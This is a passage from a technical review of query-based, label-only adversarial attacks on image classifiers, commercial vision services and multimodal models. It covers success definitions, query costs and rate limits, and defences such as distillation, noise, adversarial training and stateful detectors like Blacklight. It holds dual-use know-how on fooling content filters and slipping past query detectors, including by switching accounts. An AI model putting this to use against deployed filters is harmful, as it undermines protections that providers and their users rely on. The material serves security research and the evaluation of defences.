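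Preprocessing may also affect the results. If a service shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, independent noise in each pixel falls to a quarter of its strength, while patterns much broader than the blocks hardly change. The service could then seem robust against plain Gaussian noise and weak against smooth patterns just because of how it resizes pictures.

Providers can also replace their models without notice, so the Google model in the 2026 test was probably not the one Brunner and colleagues had tested years earlier. The drop from hundreds of queries to about 20 therefore doesn't measure progress in attack methods, especially since the earlier searches had stricter goals.

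### What counts as a success

Several tests from 2025 used transfer attacks, which the researchers prepared on their own networks. These tests reveal little about how well query-based search works, but they show how much a success rate depends on how success is defined.

Commercial services often return labels that differ from the researchers' before any attack, which can inflate reported success rates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave the expected label to 81.3 percent of unaltered images, Huawei to 64.3 percent, Baidu to 48.5 percent and Tencent to 47.0 percent. A study that counted every unexpected label as a success would therefore report a 53 percent success rate on Tencent with unaltered images. One attack in the paper reduced the share of expected labels on Tencent to 17.5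 percent. It changed the outcome for at least 63 percent of the images that Tencent had originally labelled as expected, whereas counting every unexpected label would give a success rate of 82.5 percent.

Liu and colleagues probably did not count images that Tencent had mislabelled before the attack as successes. If they had, it would be hard to explain why ADBA succeeded on only 33 percent of their images on Tencent.

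Studies also differ in how many of a service's labels must be wrong for an attack to count as a success. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested Baidu's service, which recognises over 100,000 categories, under two definitions. One required only the top label to be wrong, and the other required the correct label to be missing from the top five. Its new method beat the others by at least 5 percent under both, but the test used 60 images, so a lead of 5 percentage points is only three images.

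*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports success on 92 percent of 50 images on the same service, where success required the top three labels to be wrong. For a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 81 to 97 percent. The method first alters the image using a surrogate network, then improves it with queries. Many images fooled Baidu before the method had used all its allowed queries, so the first stage may account for much of the success.

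*GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a less demanding standard in its test on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition. Its search tries eight colour changes for one pixel at a time and keeps the best if it lowers the confidence in the correct class. With a limit of 400 queries, it can change up to 50 pixels. The published examples show this confidence falling, sometimes to zero, but the paper gives no success rate for either service. The attack is also score-based, so these results aren't evidence of what a hard-label search could do.

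All of these definitions are based only on the label. Whether a wrong label does any harm depends on what a customer's software does with it, for example whether it blocks a picture automatically or sends it to a person for review, and the tests didn't examine that.

### Models that link images and text

Some newer models, such as CLIP models, aren't limited to a fixed list of labels. They learn to match pictures with captions, and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Liu and colleagues attacked a large CLIP model using 200 photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The attacks were untargeted and used the 13-level limit. This was a research test on a downloadable model, not on a commercial service.

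| Attack | 50 queries | 1,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| ADBA | 7.5% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | 39.5% | 78.5% | 100% |

The new attack needed more queries against the CLIP model than against ResNet-50, where it had succeeded in 97.5 percent of cases within 1,000 queries. The photographs were different, however, so the model may not be the only reason for the gap. Given enough queries, the attack found a change within the limit for every photograph.

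Success is harder to define when a model answers in free text. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested transfer attacks on Qwen and ChatGLM, two Chinese models that accept images, by asking each for a one-word label. An attack succeeded if the word differed from the one for the original picture, so a change from "dog" to "puppy" would count. If the model picks its words partly at random, the answer may change when the picture doesn't, so a fair test would also need to measure how often the model gives different answers for the original picture.

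### Time and money

A request limit sets the minimum time a search takes. In their HopSkipJump paper, Chen and colleagues cited a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's vision service. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists limits for several face-recognition services. The table shows the minimum time under these limits for searches of four lengths: a typical successful search in Liu and colleagues' test, the pedestrian example, a long HopSkipJump run, and the Boundary Attack's average at full convergence on ResNet-50.

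| Service and limit | 20 queries | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free: 20 a minute | 1 minute | 50 minutes | 17 hours | 42 days |
| Face++, basic commercial plan: about 3 a second | 7 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.9 hours | 4.6 days |
| Azure Face, paid: 10 a second | 2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 33 minutes | 33 hours |
| Google vision service: 1,800 a minute | under 1 second | 33 seconds | 11 minutes | 11 hours |
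| Amazon face detection: up to 100 a second | under 1 second | 10 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 hours |

Request limits change and can differ between products from the same company. Google Cloud lists a limit of 1,800 query requests a minute for Product Search, one part of its vision service. That limit covers a customer's whole project, so spreading the requests over several computers doesn't raise it. Customers can ask for a higher quota, but Google Cloud may refuse.

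The Boundary Attack will often take longer than the time in the table, because each move depends on the answer to the previous query. If each answer takes a fifth of a second to arrive, the search can make only five queries a second, so 1.2 million queries take 67 hours instead of 11. Chen and colleagues note that HopSkipJump loses less time to such delays because it can submit most of its queries in batches.

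Searches that use more queries also cost more money. If a service charges $1 per 1,000 images, a search costs 2 cents for 20 queries, $20 for 20,000 and $1,200 for 1.2 million. An attacker would rarely need the longest search. Providers may also notice a long run of nearly identical pictures and block the account.

Cost may explain why the early tests were so small. Running the Boundary Attack to convergence on 100 photographs would take 46 days at 1,800 requests a minute, and would cost $120,000 at $1 per 1,000 images. At the same price and speed, testing the newer attacks on 5,000 randomly chosen photographs, with a limit of 50 queries each, would cost at most $250 and take less than two and a half hours.

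## Experiments with defences

The search uses only the classifier's labels, so a defence can affect it only by changing or withholding some of them. Several published defences do neither and instead hide the network's gradients, which stops many other attacks but not this one.

### Hiding the gradients

*Defensive distillation*, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an early example. The last step of most classifiers turns a score z for each class into a probability. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to this step:

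$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature. Before using the second network, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

Suppose T was 20 during training, and the scores of two competing classes differ by 40. At that temperature, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. With T at 1, the smaller probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the larger one to exactly 1. A slight change to the image then doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to decide how to alter the image.

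Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation seemed to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attacks on the scores instead of the probabilities, and the success rate returned to almost 100 percent.

The temperature doesn't affect which class has the highest score, so the network returns the same label at any temperature. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks and confirmed that a label-only search still works. On CIFAR-10, the median squared distance per coordinate was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the standard network and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the distilled one, which corresponds to a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 brightness levels. On MNIST, the distance grew by only 8 percent. The fast gradient method, which computes the gradient once and moves along it, failed on both distilled networks.

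Researchers can therefore use label-only searches to check claims of robustness, although a failed search proves little, because it may have stalled.

Some newer defences also leave classifiers open to attacks that use only the top label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* presents one that alters the returned probabilities to mislead attacks that estimate gradients from them. It never changes the top label, so it does not reduce accuracy, but a search that reads only that label would get the same results with or without it.

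### Noisy answers

A provider can also make the labels unreliable, for example by adding random noise to each image before classifying it. This is a serious problem for greedy acceptance, because the search never rechecks an image it has accepted.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the search has reached (0.31, 0.90), just inside the decision region and 0.952 from the target. An inward step of 1 percent leads to about (0.307, 0.891), where the sum x₁ + 3x₂ is 2.98 and the image no longer has the required label. If the classifier wrongly assigns it that label, the search keeps the image, which is 0.942 from the target and closer than any image in the region. Since the search never moves farther away, none of its later candidates can have the required label, and it can accept a move only when the classifier makes another mistake.

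In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how much wrong labels harm each attack. They replaced a fixed share of an MNIST network's labels with random wrong ones and ran each attack on 500 digits. Because a noisy search can end on the wrong side of the boundary, they measured the distance from the target image to the boundary in the direction of the final image. The table gives the median distances, in units that apply only to this comparison, and the median number of queries with 5 percent wrong labels.

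| Attack | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, three votes per image | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, three votes per image | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |

With reliable labels, the Boundary Attack found adversarial images closest to the originals. With 5 percent of labels wrong, its distance from the originals was 34 times as large, while HopSkipJump's was 3.5 times as large. HopSkipJump averages hundreds of answers to choose a direction, so one wrong answer has little effect there, although it can still spoil a binary search.

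Submitting each image three times and taking the majority answer did not help the Boundary Attack. The vote reduces the chance of a wrong yes from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, but over about 27,500 votes that still allows up to 200 of them. Each image would have to be submitted nine times to bring the expected number below one.

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump for classifiers with random answers. It estimates where the boundary lies and how often the answers near it are wrong, then calculates how many answers it must average. If a share e of the answers is wrong in both directions, an equally good estimate takes

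$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many answers. With 5 percent errors, that is 23 percent more, and PopSkipJump's total rose by 25 percent. With 10 percent errors, the formula gives 56 percent, but the total rose by only 26 percent. This is probably because the two kinds of error weren't equally common. When the network already mislabels a digit, a random replacement is usually another wrong label, which doesn't change the yes-or-no answer.

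Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested published defences that add noise to the image, crop it at random, or randomly switch off parts of the network. They concluded that these offer almost no extra robustness, meaning that PopSkipJump eventually found adversarial images about as close to the original as it did without them. But it sometimes needed a million queries to do so, which could be an obstacle on a service that limits or charges for queries.

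Noise also makes the classifier get ordinary users' pictures wrong more often. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, tried to reduce these errors by adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier is confident about most ordinary photographs, but a search has to work near the boundary, where the top two labels are almost tied and neither can have a probability above one half.

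They tested the idea on a CIFAR-10 network with 95 percent accuracy. The last column of the table shows the share of 100 images for which PopSkipJump failed to find an adversarial image within 20,000 queries. The maximum L2 distance was 3, or about 14 brightness levels per value.

| Noise, in brightness levels | When applied | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always | 94% | 53% |
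| 5 | Confidence below 0.97 | 94% | 62% |
| 13 | Always | 82% | 71% |
| 13 | Confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 13 | Confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 18 | Always | 65% | 60% |
| 18 | Confidence below 0.8 | 93% | 51% |

Restricting the noise clearly preserves accuracy. At 13 levels, it recovered 12 of the 13 percentage points lost with constant noise. The effect on the attack is harder to judge, because with 100 images each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

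The attack also seems to have run poorly. Zimmer and colleagues report that constant noise of 18 levels raised the failure rate by almost 13 percentage points, so about 47 percent of attacks must have failed with no defence. Yet HopSkipJump, on which PopSkipJump is based, reached a median distance of about 0.2 on undefended CIFAR-10 networks in 5,000 queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention that PopSkipJump can return an image just on the wrong side of the boundary, and this test would count such an image as a failure. On ImageNet, the attack failed on 97 percent of images without any defence, so those results can't show whether noise helps.

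### Training on adversarial images

In *adversarial training*, the defender makes adversarial images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. If this works, the decision boundary moves farther from ordinary images, so the adversarial images found by a label-only search are farther from the originals.

The size of adversarial training's effect on the Boundary Attack depends on the network and the measure. In Schott and colleagues' MNIST tests, adversarial training increased the attack's median L2 distance by only about 17 percent. On ImageNet, Level Set Traversal ended about four times as far from its targets when the network was adversarially trained, but that method uses gradients, so the effect on the Boundary Attack may be smaller.

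Zimmer and colleagues included an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 91 percent accuracy in their comparison. Against this network, PopSkipJump failed on 83 percent of the images and SurFree on 76 percent. PopSkipJump failed on only 37 percent when random cropping was used with an ordinary network of the same accuracy. JPEG compression of every image worked about as well against SurFree as adversarial training did, making it fail on 73 percent of the images, and needed no retraining.

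*Ensemble adversarial training* is meant for a different threat, transfer attacks, and trains a network on adversarial images made on other networks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to a CIFAR-10 network and tested it on images made by the fast gradient method on another network. The error rate on these images fell from 73.8 to 14.4 percent, no higher than the error rate on ordinary images for the network trained this way.

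The Boundary Attack was hardly affected. When it could change each pixel value by up to 13 brightness levels, its success rate fell from 100 to 95 percent, and the average successful run grew from 14,720 to 19,928 queries. The network's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

Better search methods may also help less against robust networks. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues compared several attacks on adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, their own attack's success rate was just over 6 percentage points higher than RayS's, and ADBA's was only 0.5 points higher. On CIFAR-10, ADBA did slightly worse than RayS.

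### Watching for similar queries

A search submits long runs of nearly identical images, which a provider can look for by keeping a record of earlier queries. This is called *stateful detection*. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such a detector usually reduces each image to a compact description and compares it with those of earlier images. If the new image is too similar to an earlier one, the provider can reject it or ban the account.

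Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first detector of this kind for adversarial images. It uses a small network to turn each query into 256 numbers. The network was trained to give similar numbers to a picture and to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new one is below a threshold. With the chosen threshold, it would flag 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images if these arrived in random order.

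The detector doesn't block the Boundary Attack, which succeeded every time in the main test, but an average run triggered 288 alarms. If the provider closes the account after each alarm, an attacker would need about 288 accounts to make one adversarial image. The alarms came about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the detector needs 50 stored images to raise an alarm and clears its store after each one.

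Storing the image descriptions takes little space. A customer making 1,800 queries a minute would submit 10.8 million images in 100 hours, and the descriptions of those images would take up 5.5 gigabytes.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, addressed the problem of attackers who simply switch accounts. Their detector compares each query with those of all customers and rejects suspicious images instead of banning anyone. It works in four steps:

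1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It cuts the image into overlapping strips and turns each one into a code with a secret one-way function.
3. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 codes match those of a single earlier image.

A small change to a picture leaves most of its codes unchanged, while two unrelated photographs share hardly any. A fingerprint takes about 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need roughly 2 gigabytes. Looking up matching codes is also much faster than comparing whole images, which would take 23 minutes to check one new photograph against a million stored ones.

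In Li and colleagues' main tests, Blacklight detected every attack, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary test images. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect than the others, which they attributed to its distant starting image and slow convergence. The table shows the results for the Boundary Attack, with 50 attacks on ImageNet and 100 on each of the other collections. The last column gives the median length of an attack without the defence.

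| Images | Queries before first alarm | Attack queries flagged | Median queries to succeed, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 62% | over 100,000 |
| Traffic signs | 22 | 64% | over 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 69% | 2,076 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 95% | 69,509 |

When Blacklight rejected the images it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 result is the most informative, because attacks on the undefended classifier were quick. On MNIST and traffic signs, more than half of the attacks would have failed within that limit even without Blacklight. Blacklight missed some attacks in further tests that allowed larger changes to the image or simulated much more efficient searches.

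On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector. The older detector flagged only 1 percent of the Boundary Attack's queries, and 82 percent of attacks succeeded. These results reflect how the detector responds to an alarm more than how well it recognises similar images. It clears its store after every alarm, so it can flag at most about one query in 51. Clearing the store is reasonable only if each new account costs the attacker something.

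*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers who adapt to these detectors have since made them less effective. But unmodified attacks are still easy to detect. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 test, all but one of the existing hard-label attacks triggered Blacklight every time, and the remaining one triggered it in 95 percent of cases.

False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. Even a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 wrongly flagged images for every million harmless queries. The early tests also used unrelated photographs, whereas a real customer might submit nearly identical frames from a security camera.

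*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* tested this in 2026 by mixing attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. It also introduced a detector that finds groups of similar images, then checks how the classifier's confidence changes from one image to the next. In an attack, each image depends on earlier answers, so the confidence values tend to be correlated over time. The table shows results for the first 50 queries of 20 Boundary Attack runs.

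| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | False alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% | 28% | 83% | 49% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 73% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| New detector | 100% | 0% | 98% | 9% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. These made up 29 percent of the harmless images, so flagging all of them would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 figure. A service that receives few sequences of stills would have far fewer false alarms, but tuning Blacklight to tolerate such sequences let many attack queries through.

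The new detector's low rate of false alarms depends on harmless sequences showing no trend in confidence. The stills in this test arrived in random order, which would hide any natural trend, such as fading daylight. A second test used 100 sequences of 50 successive stills and also produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the stills covered few scenes, and 50 frames may be too few to show slow changes.

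### When some queries cost more than others

Many classifiers are used to block content such as malware or obscene pictures. An attacker starts from an image that the filter allows and moves toward one that it blocks. Each time the search loses the required label, the attacker has submitted an image that the filter flags as bad. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that these queries are riskier for the attacker than the others, because they can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Counting all queries equally, as most studies do, can therefore make an attack look more practical than it is.

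Greedy acceptance does badly by this measure because the search locates the boundary by crossing it. In the flat-boundary model, the search is fastest when only 27 percent of its sideways steps keep the label, so the filter would flag the other 73 percent. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) puts the share at about half for existing decision-based attacks. Even at that rate, a search of 10,000 queries would submit about 5,000 bad images.

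The total cost of an attack can be written as

$$\text{cost}=u+c\,f$$

where u is the number of unflagged queries, f is the number of flagged ones, and c is how many times as much a flagged query costs. Comparisons based on total queries assume that c is 1. Suppose one attack uses 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, and another uses 100,000, of which 1,000 are flagged. The first is cheaper if c is below 23.5, and the second is cheaper above that.

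Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed moderately more queries in total, and others needed far more. *Rewriting the Budget* objects that this approach does not count unflagged queries, even though such attacks can use millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. The reduction may also be too small to avoid notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even the improved attacks submit a few hundred flagged queries, which is more than enough to alert a defender.
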